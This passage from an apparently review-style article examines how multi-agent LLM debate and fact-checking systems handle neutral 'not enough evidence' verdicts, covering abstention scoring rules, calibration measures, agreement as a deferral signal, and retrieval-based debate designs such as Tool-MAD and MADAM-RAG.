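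Dong and colleagues found the same separation in a different task, where 44 open models had to judge whether an action was worth taking. On an outside test of when to use software tools, gemma-2-9b rarely used a tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini used one most of the time, yet their balanced accuracy was nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Dong and colleagues then trained four models to act more readily and detected no significant change in discrimination. On further tests, accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had initially acted too rarely, and generally held steady or fell where it had acted too often. Making a system more decisive therefore helps only if its threshold was too high for the task.

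A new model version can change readiness to act, discrimination, or both. In Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain tests, a newer DeepSeek model was more ready to act than its predecessor, but its discrimination rose only from 1.27 to 1.32. GPT-5.5 was also more ready to act than GPT-5.4, and its discrimination rose from 1.37 to 1.78.

None of this shows that larger models are generally more reluctant. Joren and colleagues found the opposite in question answering, where large models tended to answer despite insufficient context. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical packets, a 122-billion-parameter (122B) Qwen model returned "not enough information" on 28 of the 215 claims whose reference verdict was "supported" or "refuted". A 27B Qwen model did so on 37, the 9B model on 17, and a 30B Nemotron model on 82. In tests by Dong and colleagues, two releases of one 24B Mistral model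 had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral.

Discrimination does tend to improve with size. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) found that larger models in a family were generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Dong and colleagues found much the same, except in Qwen 3.5, where discrimination peaked at 9B. Pavlíček and colleagues compared the 9B and 27B models from that same family, so their result may not carry over to others. They also developed the judge's prompt with the 9B model and switched off step-by-step reasoning in all the models, and either choice may have hurt the larger model's performance.

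### When a neutral verdict pays

Whether the 27B judge's reluctance is a fault depends on what a wrong decision costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A system whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points from committing. This is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

With *L* = 1, the system should commit when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *L* = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to argue that ordinary accuracy scoring encourages guessing. Accuracy corresponds to *L* = 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores retrieval systems with a penalty of 4, which puts the break-even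 point at 80%.

Applying the rule to the fixed-evidence counts changes the ranking. In the two right-hand columns, a verdict of "not enough evidence" gets no credit even when it is correct.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Net score, *L* = 1 | Net score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 114 | 16 |
| 9B judge | 186 | 103 | 3 |
| 9B Tribunal | 164 | 94 | 22 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 90 | 34 |
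| 9B Tribunal, 27B auditor | 153 | 87 | 25 |

When the penalty rises to 3, the 9B judge falls from second place to last, and the 27B judge moves to first. The 9B judge made 57 more decisions than the 27B judge, with 35 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty *L* is below 35/22, or about 1.6. With a penalty of 9, every procedure in the table would do worse than one that always abstained.

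By the same rule, the untrained Llama moderator in DebateCV did better than its many false neutral verdicts suggest. On retrieved evidence, at least 194 of its 267 correct verdicts were non-neutral, because only 73 claims have a neutral reference verdict. Subtracting its roughly 68 wrong non-neutral verdicts leaves a net score of at least 126 with *L* = 1, compared with at most 35 for Llama alone. For a publisher who would rather leave a claim open than get it wrong, the debate was a clear improvement over Llama alone.

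Benchmarks such as AVeriTeC use neither kind of penalty. They treat "not enough evidence" as one more label, which earns full credit if the annotators chose it and nothing otherwise. The best policy is therefore to give the most likely label, even if its probability is low. Suppose a system assigns probabilities of 40% to "refuted", 35% to "not enough evidence" and 25% to "supported". Answering "refuted" gives the highest expected label accuracy, despite a 60% chance of being wrong, but with a penalty of 1, abstaining has a higher expected score.

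When answers are scored by label, the value of neutrality also depends on the mix of claims. The 9B judge was right on 70% of the supported and refuted claims and 73% of the "not enough evidence" claims, while the 27B judge was right on 56% and 84%. Excluding conflicting claims, the 27B judge would be more accurate overall only if more than about 55% of the claims lacked evidence, far above the share in the AVeriTeC sets. This threshold is rough because the judges' scores on the 45 "not enough evidence" claims differed by only five claims.

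Kalai and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule alone can change the assessment of a cautious method. They had a model answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent, much like requiring a unanimous vote of two. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so the method failed by the usual measure. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, however, the method raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions.

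Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the prompt so that a model can adjust its threshold. The four frontier models they tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below a system that always abstains.

Small models respond much less to a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. The threshold had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right. A debate prompt that offers "not enough evidence" may likewise produce many neutral verdicts without the system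 accounting for the consequences of an error.

### Letting the Tribunal override the judge only when it decides

The Tribunal's abstentions do no harm if the judge's verdict can replace them. Pavlíček and colleagues call this rule "replacement". A certificate overrides the judge's verdict, but the verdict stands if the hearing abstains or fails. They calculated the outcome from verdicts already recorded.

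| Judge | Tribunal | Judge alone | With replacement | Gain (points) | Correct verdicts overturned, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9B in all roles | 186 | 195 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 9B | 9B, 27B auditor | 186 | 197 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 27B | 27B in all roles | 156 | 176 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| 27B | 27B, 9B auditor | 156 | 186 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 27B | 27B, Gemma auditor | 156 | 177 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| 27B | Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma | 156 | 176 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

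Every combination improved on its judge, although the interval for the first gain reaches zero. Before the run, Pavlíček and colleagues had predicted that certificates would overturn at most 2% of the judge's correct verdicts, but every Tribunal exceeded that. In the first row, the certificates corrected 16 verdicts and overturned 7 correct ones.

Replacement can turn a neutral verdict into a decision but not the reverse, because "not enough evidence" cannot be certified. This helps to explain why the 27B judge, which decides less often, gained the most from replacement. Its best result was 186 correct verdicts, with the 9B auditor. The 9B judge alone got the same number correct in about a third of the time the 27B judge takes for a single reading.

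The gain also seems to depend on how differently the two stages err. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much two procedures' errors overlap on the same claims, on a scale where 0 is the overlap their accuracies alone would produce and 1 is complete overlap. Errors in the certificates from the 9B auditor with 27B proposers overlapped least with their judge's errors (0.34), and these certificates brought the largest gain. Using a model from a different developer did not ensure different errors, since the 27B Qwen judge's errors overlapped more with the Gemma judge's (0.78) than with those of the 9B Qwen model (0.52).

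Replacement only adds decisions, so it does worst when the evidence is missing. On packets that contained only distractors, certificates from the all-9B Tribunal lowered the 9B judge's abstention rate by 5 points, and certificates from the Tribunal with the 27B auditor lowered it by 1.7 points.

A corrected label may also rest on a bad argument. In an earlier trial with retrieved web pages, replacement raised a 9B judge from 39 to 42 correct verdicts out of 100 without overturning any correct ones. Pavlíček and colleagues read the three new certificates and found faulty reasoning in two.

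## What neutral answers do to calibration

Accuracy measures whether a verdict is right, but a system can also state how confident it is. Someone who has to act on "probably false" needs to know whether such claims turn out false 55% or 95% of the time. A system that constantly hedges can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and still give its users almost nothing to act on.

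### Calibration and resolution

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Refine and Align*, give the standard formula, which sorts answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accₘ − confₘ|

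Bin *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *n* answers, accₘ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a system gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

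- Reliability = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
- Resolution = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × (*o*ₖ − *ō*)²
- Uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of claims assigned probability *f*ₖ, *o*ₖ is the share of those claims that are true, and *ō* is the share of all claims that are true. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is high when claims assigned high probabilities are true much more often than the others. Uncertainty depends only on the claims.

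Suppose half the claims in a set are true, and three agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The first always answers 50%. The second answers 80% or 20% and is on the correct side of 50% for 75% of the claims. The third is on the correct side equally often but always answers 100% or 0%.

| Agent | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
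| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the agent that says 80% or 20%, the Brier score is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19. The agent that always says 50% has the best calibration error in the table, but its estimates are useless for telling true claims from false ones. The agent that is always certain has the same Brier score as the 50% agent because its estimates, though informative, are far too extreme. A user who knows this can read "100%" as 75%, but no such correction can make a constant 50% informative.

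An agent that hedges on every claim can give a probability other than 50%. In the AVeriTeC development set, 61% of claims are refuted, so an agent that gave every claim a 61% chance of being refuted would have a calibration error of 0. It would also have no resolution, because its probabilities would not distinguish refuted claims from the rest.

Many studies of debate measure discrimination with AUROC instead of reporting resolution or the Brier score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Giving every answer the same confidence also results in 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so inflating them all equally doesn't change it.

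### Two probabilities behind one verdict

Suppose the moderator in the Eastmere debate returns "not enough evidence" with 90% confidence. The 90% is the probability that the evidence doesn't settle whether the council banned petrol leaf blowers. A resident who owns one wants to know the probability of the ban itself, which this answer doesn't give.

Say the moderator gives the remaining probability to "supported" (6%) and "refuted" (4%), and assume that supported claims are true and refuted ones false. If *q* is the chance that the claim is true when the evidence leaves it open, then

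P(true) = 0.06 + 0.90*q*.

Since *q* can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the claim's probability can be anywhere from 6% to 96%. If 60% of councils with a record like Eastmere's adopted the ban, the claim's probability is 60%. If only 10% did, it is 15%. The moderator could return the same verdict with the same confidence in both cases, and that confidence would be calibrated if the evidence was insufficient in 90% of such cases.

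A neutral verdict can also hide information about whether a claim is true. In the fixed-evidence study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 27B judge answered "not enough information" on 154 of 300 claims. Annotators had labelled 59 of those claims "supported" and at most 32 "refuted". The full sample had 105 of each, so the judge was at least 1.8 times as likely to give this answer on a supported claim as on a refuted one. Its neutral verdict was therefore mild evidence that the claim was true.

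Without a neutral option, a system can confuse the two probabilities in the opposite direction. The models in Kota's experiment had good reason to be confident that old forecasts proved nothing about the S&P 500, but a reader would interpret their confidence in "no" as confidence that the index had stayed below the level in question.

Neutral verdicts also affect which answers a calibration score covers. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 55% confidence and is right on 55, and gives 100 more with 95% confidence and is right on 80. Its calibration error across all 200 is 0.075. If it raises its commitment threshold and abstains on the first hundred, its calibration error doubles to 0.15, although its confidence in the remaining answers is unchanged and its accuracy on decided questions rises from 67.5% to 80%. A calibration score for decided answers is therefore hard to interpret without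 the system's coverage.

### Confidence in a panel that judges evidence

Ji's panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents judged whether supplied evidence supported a claim. This comes closest to the setting in which debate systems give neutral verdicts. Each agent stated its confidence in both rounds, and after the second round the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.10.

Discussion made confidence slightly more informative, raising AUROC from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second. But the agents mostly kept their initial confidence, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two rounds.

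Higher confidence also did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Judgements with a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, so they were well calibrated. Those with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, at least 32 points below their stated confidence.

Ji also measured the agents' hedging in a sample of 3,000 written arguments. Its correlations with stated confidence (−0.01) and correctness (−0.03) were both indistinguishable from zero. An agent that writes "the evidence may suggest" is not necessarily less sure or more often wrong than one that writes "the evidence shows". A moderator that took cautious wording as a sign of weak evidence would be responding to writing style.

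### What more discussion does to confidence

Pandey and colleagues measured calibration error directly in debates about images. Four small models first answered a question about a picture independently. A new group of agents then took over those answers, with more agents assigned to the more popular ones. These agents argued for their positions and rated one another's arguments. They then read one argument on each side and gave their final answers, and the majority answer became the result of the debate.

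On yes-or-no questions about medical scans, this debate had a calibration error of 0.146. Gemma 3 4B alone did much worse, at 0.375, while Phi-4, the model behind the debating agents, did slightly better, at 0.134. But Phi-4 answered 58.0% of questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for the debate. In the debate's worst confidence bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.82, so at least one group of answers was very misleading despite the good average.

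Additional rounds raised the calibration error from 0.146 to 0.188. Pandey and colleagues report this in one sentence and do not give the number of rounds or the change in accuracy, so it is only weak evidence that longer debates harm calibration.

Their way of calculating the system's confidence may contribute, because it averages the confidence of only the agents that support the winning answer. If three agents answer "yes" and two answer "no", all with 90% confidence, the system reports "yes" with 90% confidence. Disagreement doesn't lower the figure, and further rounds could raise it if they made the winning side more confident.

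In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested confidence in homogeneous panels of ten small models over three rounds. For comparison, other agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, or after reading solutions to unrelated problems. The last three columns show how many percentage points more confident the agents with correct answers were than those with wrong ones.

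| Model and questions | Confidence after debate | Accuracy after debate | Gap after debate | Gap after revising alone | Gap after unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 97.9% | 56.1% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 98.1% | 14.4% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 89.3% | 36.9% | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exam questions | 95.1% | 59.9% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
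| Ministral 3 8B, exam questions | 98.9% | 59.0% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 84.7% | 43.8% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The agents were extremely overconfident, but debate was not the main reason. Agents that revised alone were about as confident, and the difference between confidence and accuracy was larger after debate in only three of the six cases. Debate consistently narrowed the gap in confidence between correct and wrong agents. But reading solutions to unrelated problems narrowed it about as much, so persuasion by peers may not be the cause. Any long text from other agents could have the same effect.

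An agent that is 98% confident in nearly everything has almost as little resolution as one that is always 50% confident, but its user is more likely to act on a wrong answer.

Confidence calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words can be more informative than the confidence it states. For example, *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) uses such a measure to decide which questions need a debate. Answers that scored 0.99 or higher were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those below 0.50.

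How useful these probabilities are seems to depend on the agent's role. In Keramati, Cheok and colleagues' *The Confident Liar* (2026), one agent argued for an essay's score and another criticised the argument. A separate model then marked serious failures in their reasoning. Word probabilities identified these failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the first agent but only 0.634 for the critic. If this holds for claim verification, a system that weighs objections by the critic's confidence will often give too much weight to bad ones.

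Developers can also correct confidence after the debate. One standard method, Platt scaling, uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts a system's confidence into the observed rate of correct answers. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that Platt scaling lowered calibration error in the final round. But a rising curve keeps answers ranked in the same order by confidence, so it cannot improve AUROC. If correct and wrong answers have the same confidence before the correction, they will after it too.

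### Agreement as a substitute for confidence

Many systems use agreement among agents as a measure of confidence. A medical system might answer when all its agents agree and otherwise abstain and refer the question to a clinician. This works only if agents agree more often when they are right.

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three agents with different specialist roles analysed each question separately and voted. They then read a short summary of all three analyses and voted again. A final call to the model chose the system's answer. The table shows the results for the 1,272 English questions. AUROC measures how well the level of agreement separated correct final answers from wrong ones.

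| Model | Unanimous votes, before → after | Accuracy of unanimous votes, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.2% → 96.8% | 89.9% → 84.5% | 0.692 → 0.543 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3% → 96.1% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 0.678 → 0.573 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8% → 83.7% | 79.9% → 70.9% | 0.669 → 0.572 |

Consultation made the agents unanimous more often, but it also made unanimity a less reliable sign that their answer was right. Overall accuracy barely changed. For Qwen3 32B, a majority vote before consultation was right on 84.1% of questions, and the final answer was right on 83.3%. But when the questions are grouped by whether the vote was unanimous, resolution fell from roughly 0.015 before consultation to roughly 0.004 after it, a loss that accuracy alone doesn't show.

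The cause was how the agents came to agree, rather than agreement itself. When two agents shared an answer and a third dissented, the dissenter switched to their answer in 63–78% of cases if it had been wrong and in 59–72% if it had been right. Nguyen and colleagues simulated the second vote under different rules. When dissenters switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, AUROC fell to 0.54–0.57, much as in the experiment. When only wrong dissenters switched, AUROC stayed at 0.61–0.68, even though the agents were unanimous about as often.

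Agents that vote unanimously after consultation may have agreed from the start or been split two to one. On the English questions, their final answer was right 81–94% of the time if they had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time if they had been split. If a hospital used Qwen3 32B and referred the 20% of questions with the least agreement to a clinician, the error rate on the remaining questions would be 10.2% using the votes from before consultation and 15.5% using the votes from after it. With no referrals, the error rate would be 16.7%.

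AUROC also fell on the Vietnamese questions when the three agents ran on different models (from 0.681 to 0.574) and when they read one another's full analyses instead of a summary.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a medical system that retrieves documents. The system samples eight answers, searches for evidence if they disagree, and repeats this until they agree or eight rounds have passed. On three benchmarks, agreement in the first round had an AUROC of 0.64–0.70, while agreement at the end was at chance (0.50–0.51). This is almost inevitable because the system stops when all the answers match, so nearly every question ends with full agreement. The prompt for later rounds also includes an instruction to give more certain answers.

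The number of rounds before agents agreed was more informative. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, answers agreed on immediately were wrong 13.4% of the time, while those agreed on in the fourth round were wrong 58.2% of the time. Hard questions probably cause both long discussions and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that discussion caused the errors. Even immediate agreement is poor evidence that an answer is correct when questions are hard enough. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous first-round answers were wrong.

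Discussion reduces disagreement, so a system that abstains only when its agents disagree can end up abstaining too rarely. With Qwen3 32B, Nguyen and colleagues' agents failed to agree on 18.8% of the English questions before consultation and on 3.2% afterwards. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that systems that stopped at consensus never referred a case to a person and had error rates of up to 32.1%. Abstaining too rarely is the opposite of the non-committal default that He and colleagues found in moderators.

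### How confident debaters can produce a neutral verdict

Debaters with opposing roles can both become more certain. In Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models debated policy motions in pairs over three rounds. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Exactly one side wins a debate, so the average should be 50% if the models are calibrated. In 60 debates between different models, the average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. By the end, both debaters put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of these debates.

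Differences in skill cannot explain this. When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the instructions also stated that each side had exactly a 50% chance, average confidence began at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. Asking the debaters to consider why their opponent might win reduced the increase to about three points.

These results concern confidence in winning, not confidence that a claim is true. A debater can reasonably expect to win with a weak case if it argues well. The motions also came without retrieved evidence, and the models judging the debates often disagreed about who had won. But the overconfidence doesn't depend on the judges' decisions, because two opponents cannot both have an 83% chance of winning.

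Overconfident debaters can still produce a neutral verdict. Suppose the affirmative debater is 83% confident that a claim is true and the negative debater is 83% confident that it is false. The negative debater therefore gives the claim a 17% chance of being true, and the two estimates average 50%. If this happens on every claim, the combined estimates match those of the agent that always says 50%. On a balanced set, they would have a calibration error of 0 and no resolution, even though both debaters are badly calibrated.

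A more careful moderator would check whether debaters tend to be more confident when they are right, rather than simply average the two sides' confidence. If debaters are equally confident on both sides of every claim, their confidence doesn't indicate which side is right, and the moderator has to rely on the evidence and the arguments. That should not produce a neutral verdict when the evidence settles the claim, unless the moderator treats the disagreement itself as a sign of uncertainty.

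An aggregation rule can have the same effect. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), one agent proposes an answer from text and images, and a verifier can approve it, request a revision or abstain. If the two still disagree in the third round, the system abstains, however confident each of them is.

In a single debate, the debaters can be overconfident in their sides and the moderator can then be overconfident in a neutral verdict, for example by assigning 95% confidence to "not enough evidence" on a claim that the evidence settles. However, this account combines results from separate experiments. Prasad and Nguyen had judges choose a winner, so their study cannot show how often overconfident debaters lead to neutral verdicts.

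### Calibration when the evidence is thin

None of these measurements shows how calibration changes when researchers deliberately remove evidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna, Nguyen and colleagues, and Prasad and Nguyen gave their agents no documents. Pandey and colleagues used questions about images and required the agents to give a definite answer. Wang and colleagues' system retrieved documents, but their results do not separate questions the documents settled from those the documents left open.

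Ji's agents read supplied evidence, but there were only two labels, so we can't tell from the results whether confidence was less accurate when evidence was missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports that models' estimates of whether their own answers are true become less well calibrated on unfamiliar data, though such data can still contain all the evidence a model needs.

In work on single models, Joren and colleagues found a benefit from adding a sufficiency label to a model's confidence. This suggests that confidence alone does not fully reflect missing evidence.

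The counts from DebateCV allow a more direct estimate. On retrieved evidence, the untrained Llama moderator gave about 165 wrong neutral verdicts. Only 73 claims had a neutral reference verdict, so at most 73 / (73 + 165) = 31% of the moderator's neutral verdicts were correct. For Llama working alone, which gave about 79 wrong neutral verdicts, the upper limit is 48%. Measured against the annotators' labels, the moderator would have been overconfident if it had stated an average confidence above 31% in its neutral verdicts.

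Some of those verdicts may have been warranted, because the search could have missed evidence that the annotators had. The fixed-evidence study mostly avoids this problem, and its single judges show a similar pattern. When they answered "not enough information", the 9B judge agreed with the annotators 34% of the time and the 27B judge agreed 25% of the time.

The link between the non-committal default and poor calibration is therefore partly inferred. The counts show that neutral verdicts often disagree with the annotators' labels, but not how confident the moderators were in those verdicts. If moderators are as confident in "not enough evidence" as the agents in these experiments were in their other answers, their neutral verdicts are badly overconfident.

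## Designs that bring more or different evidence into the debate

When a packet doesn't settle a claim, agents are right to abstain, and more debate can't change that. They need new evidence to justify a decision, such as the minutes of the April meeting in the Eastmere example. In the matched comparison by Pitre and colleagues, retrieval roughly halved the rate of wrong answers.

However, more evidence doesn't solve every problem. A moderator that stays neutral when its packet settles the claim may also stay neutral with a bigger packet. More pages on the subject can also lead a system to take sides on claims that those pages leave open, as the 9B judge did when Pavlíček and colleagues let it search all of Wikipedia. A good design would make a system less likely to stay neutral when the evidence settles a claim, without making it more likely to take sides when the evidence doesn't.

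### Searching again after every round

The two debaters in Jeong and colleagues' Tool-MAD, one with a store of Wikipedia articles and the other with web search, can search again after every round. The debate has five steps:

1. Each debater writes a query based on the claim, gets the three best matches from its own source, and answers "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info".
2. A model scores each answer for faithfulness, which is the share of its statements that the retrieved documents support. It also scores relevance by writing questions that the answer could be a reply to and measuring how close they are in meaning to the original claim.
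3. If the debaters agree, and both answers score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance, the debate ends.
4. Otherwise, each debater reads the other's answer, keeps or rewrites its query, searches again and gives a new answer.
5. If three rounds pass without an agreement that meets the thresholds, a judge reads the whole history and the average scores, and gives the verdict.

Jeong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at typical scores. Most relevance scores were above 0.8, while many faithfulness scores fell between 0.7 and 0.8, so a stricter limit would have rejected many reasonable answers. But their pseudocode adds up each debater's scores across rounds before comparing them with the thresholds. Taken literally, this would let a debater pass in the second round with a faithfulness score of only 0.4 in each of the first two rounds.

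Neither score is meant to detect unwarranted neutrality. On a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in, the first queries returned only figures for single seasons, which led to "not enough info". A rewritten query for the career total then found 1,860, and the system reached the correct verdict. But an answer explaining that the documents cover only single seasons could be faithful and relevant. If both debaters had given such an answer in the first round, the debate could have ended before either tried a better query.

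The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on 200 claims from each dataset.

| Dataset | Model alone | Debate without documents | Debate after a single retrieval | Tool-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia claims) | 62.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| FEVEROUS (Wikipedia text and tables) | 37.0% | 36.5% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| FAVIQ (claims based on search questions) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 75.5% | 77.5% |
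| AVeriTeC | 33.0% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% |

Most of the improvement came from having documents. A single retrieval before the debate raised average accuracy from 52.9% to 68.0%, and Tool-MAD raised it to 71.0%. Each dataset had only 200 claims, so Tool-MAD's lead over a single retrieval is uncertain on any one dataset. On AVeriTeC, for example, the 95% interval for Tool-MAD runs from 56% to 69%. The lead was much larger with Llama 3.3 70B (74.0% against 56.5%), but the single-retrieval debate was a weak baseline there because it did worse than Llama alone.

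Using different sources mattered more than rewriting the queries. Across the four datasets, two debaters with the Wikipedia store averaged 63.3% accuracy, two with web search averaged 62.9%, and a pair with one of each averaged 71.0%. Rewriting added 2.5 points on FEVEROUS, 2 on FEVER, 1 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ, or at most five claims out of 200. Using the scores to control the debate helped most on FAVIQ, where it added 4.5 points. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round and fell slightly in the fourth.

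Live search also makes the results harder to interpret. For a claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, the search found that the chief had recently died, which contradicted a reference verdict based on older information. A search could also find the published fact-check behind an AVeriTeC claim, letting the debaters copy its verdict.

Jeong and colleagues write that debate without documents often defaults to "Not Enough Info" when evidence is insufficient, but they don't report a rate of false neutral verdicts for any system. Their evidence that new searches correct such verdicts is a set of individual cases, such as the one about Ott. It is also unclear how often Tool-MAD reaches a definite verdict on claims that it should leave open.

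### Debating whether the evidence is enough

In Debate-Augmented RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), agents debate whether another search is needed (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*). The system first searches for the question as written. A proponent then argues that the results are sufficient, a challenger proposes dropping, rewriting or adding queries, and a judge chooses between them. The debate continues until the queries stop changing or three rounds have passed.

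The agents debate the answer only after that. One starts from the retrieved documents and the other from memory, and after three rounds a judge picks one of their answers. Hu and colleagues tested each stage separately with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions per dataset. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the reference.

| Dataset | Retrieval, no debate | Debate about retrieval only | Debate about the answer only | Both |
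|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2% | 38.2% | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 57.2% | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| PopQA | 37.6% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (linked facts) | 14.8% | 16.0% | 26.0% | 28.8% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 25.8% | 28.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 62.6% | 64.6% | 68.8% | 69.2% |

The full system helped most on 2WikiMultihopQA, but nearly all of that gain came from debating the answer. Debating retrieval alone changed scores by −3.6 to +2.4 points.

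The agents seem to have accepted the evidence too easily. They ended with an average of 1.06 to 1.17 queries per question, so at most 17% of questions on any dataset gained an extra query, although the judge could also approve replacement queries. For 338 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and 331 from HotpotQA, about two thirds of each sample, the reference answer did not appear in the retrieved documents. Some of those answers could still have been inferred, but probably not most.

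On these questions, debating the answer raised the share of exact matches from 7.1% to 19.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 9.3% to 17.4% on HotpotQA. The agent that answered from memory probably helped, since Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell on all six datasets when every agent could read the documents. But more than 80% of the answers still did not match, and the judge had to pick one of the two agents' answers. A fact-checker who needs evidence for each verdict would have to treat many of these answers as unsupported.

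### One agent for each document

Evidence can also be unbalanced, with several documents supporting one answer and only one supporting another. Wang, Prasad and colleagues designed MADAM-RAG for such cases. Each agent reads one document and answers from it alone. An aggregator then combines the answers and explains its choice, and the agents can revise their answers after reading the explanation. The exchange ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. In the researchers' example of the two Michael Jordans, the aggregator should keep both real birth years and drop the false one.

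Wang, Prasad and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. With Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG scored 43.1% on questions with contradictory documents, compared with 27.3% when the model read all the documents in one prompt. On ambiguous questions, the scores were 58.2% and 54.2%. The lead shrank to 1.8 points (34.4% against 32.6%) on RAMDocs, a dataset that combines ambiguity, false information and irrelevant documents.

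Separate agents helped keep answers that had little support. In a test on 200 questions with two valid answers, one answer always had a single supporting document and the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, the single prompt's accuracy fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy was more stable. Misinformation had a larger effect. Adding up to three documents with the same false answer reduced the single prompt's accuracy by 46%. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also dropped but remained higher.

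The aggregator made the system more cautious. A larger share of the answers the system returned were correct, but it missed slightly more valid answers. Wang, Prasad and colleagues consider this a worthwhile tradeoff when some documents are false.

Giving each agent a single document is riskier when each document holds only part of the evidence. In the made-up example about Acme's founder, each agent would read only one of the three passages needed and could rightly answer "not enough evidence", although the passages together settle the claim. The aggregator could reach a verdict only if the agents also reported what their passages contained. The tests of MADAM-RAG focused on competing answers, so they don't show how well it would handle evidence split across documents.

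### Giving forecasters different evidence

InfoDelphi divides the evidence to keep agents from all making the same mistakes. Li and colleagues, who derived the formula for correlated errors, built it to forecast yes-or-no questions, mostly from prediction markets. A program ranks up to 20 documents by relevance, gives the top half to all three agents, and divides the rest among them.

Each agent then writes a probability and an argument that cites documents. The other agents see the argument but not the probability, and the program adds every cited document in full to their evidence. After the second round, the program averages the three probabilities. Because the models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", it then moves the average *m* towards 30%:

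forecast = 0.30 + *w*(*m* − 0.30),

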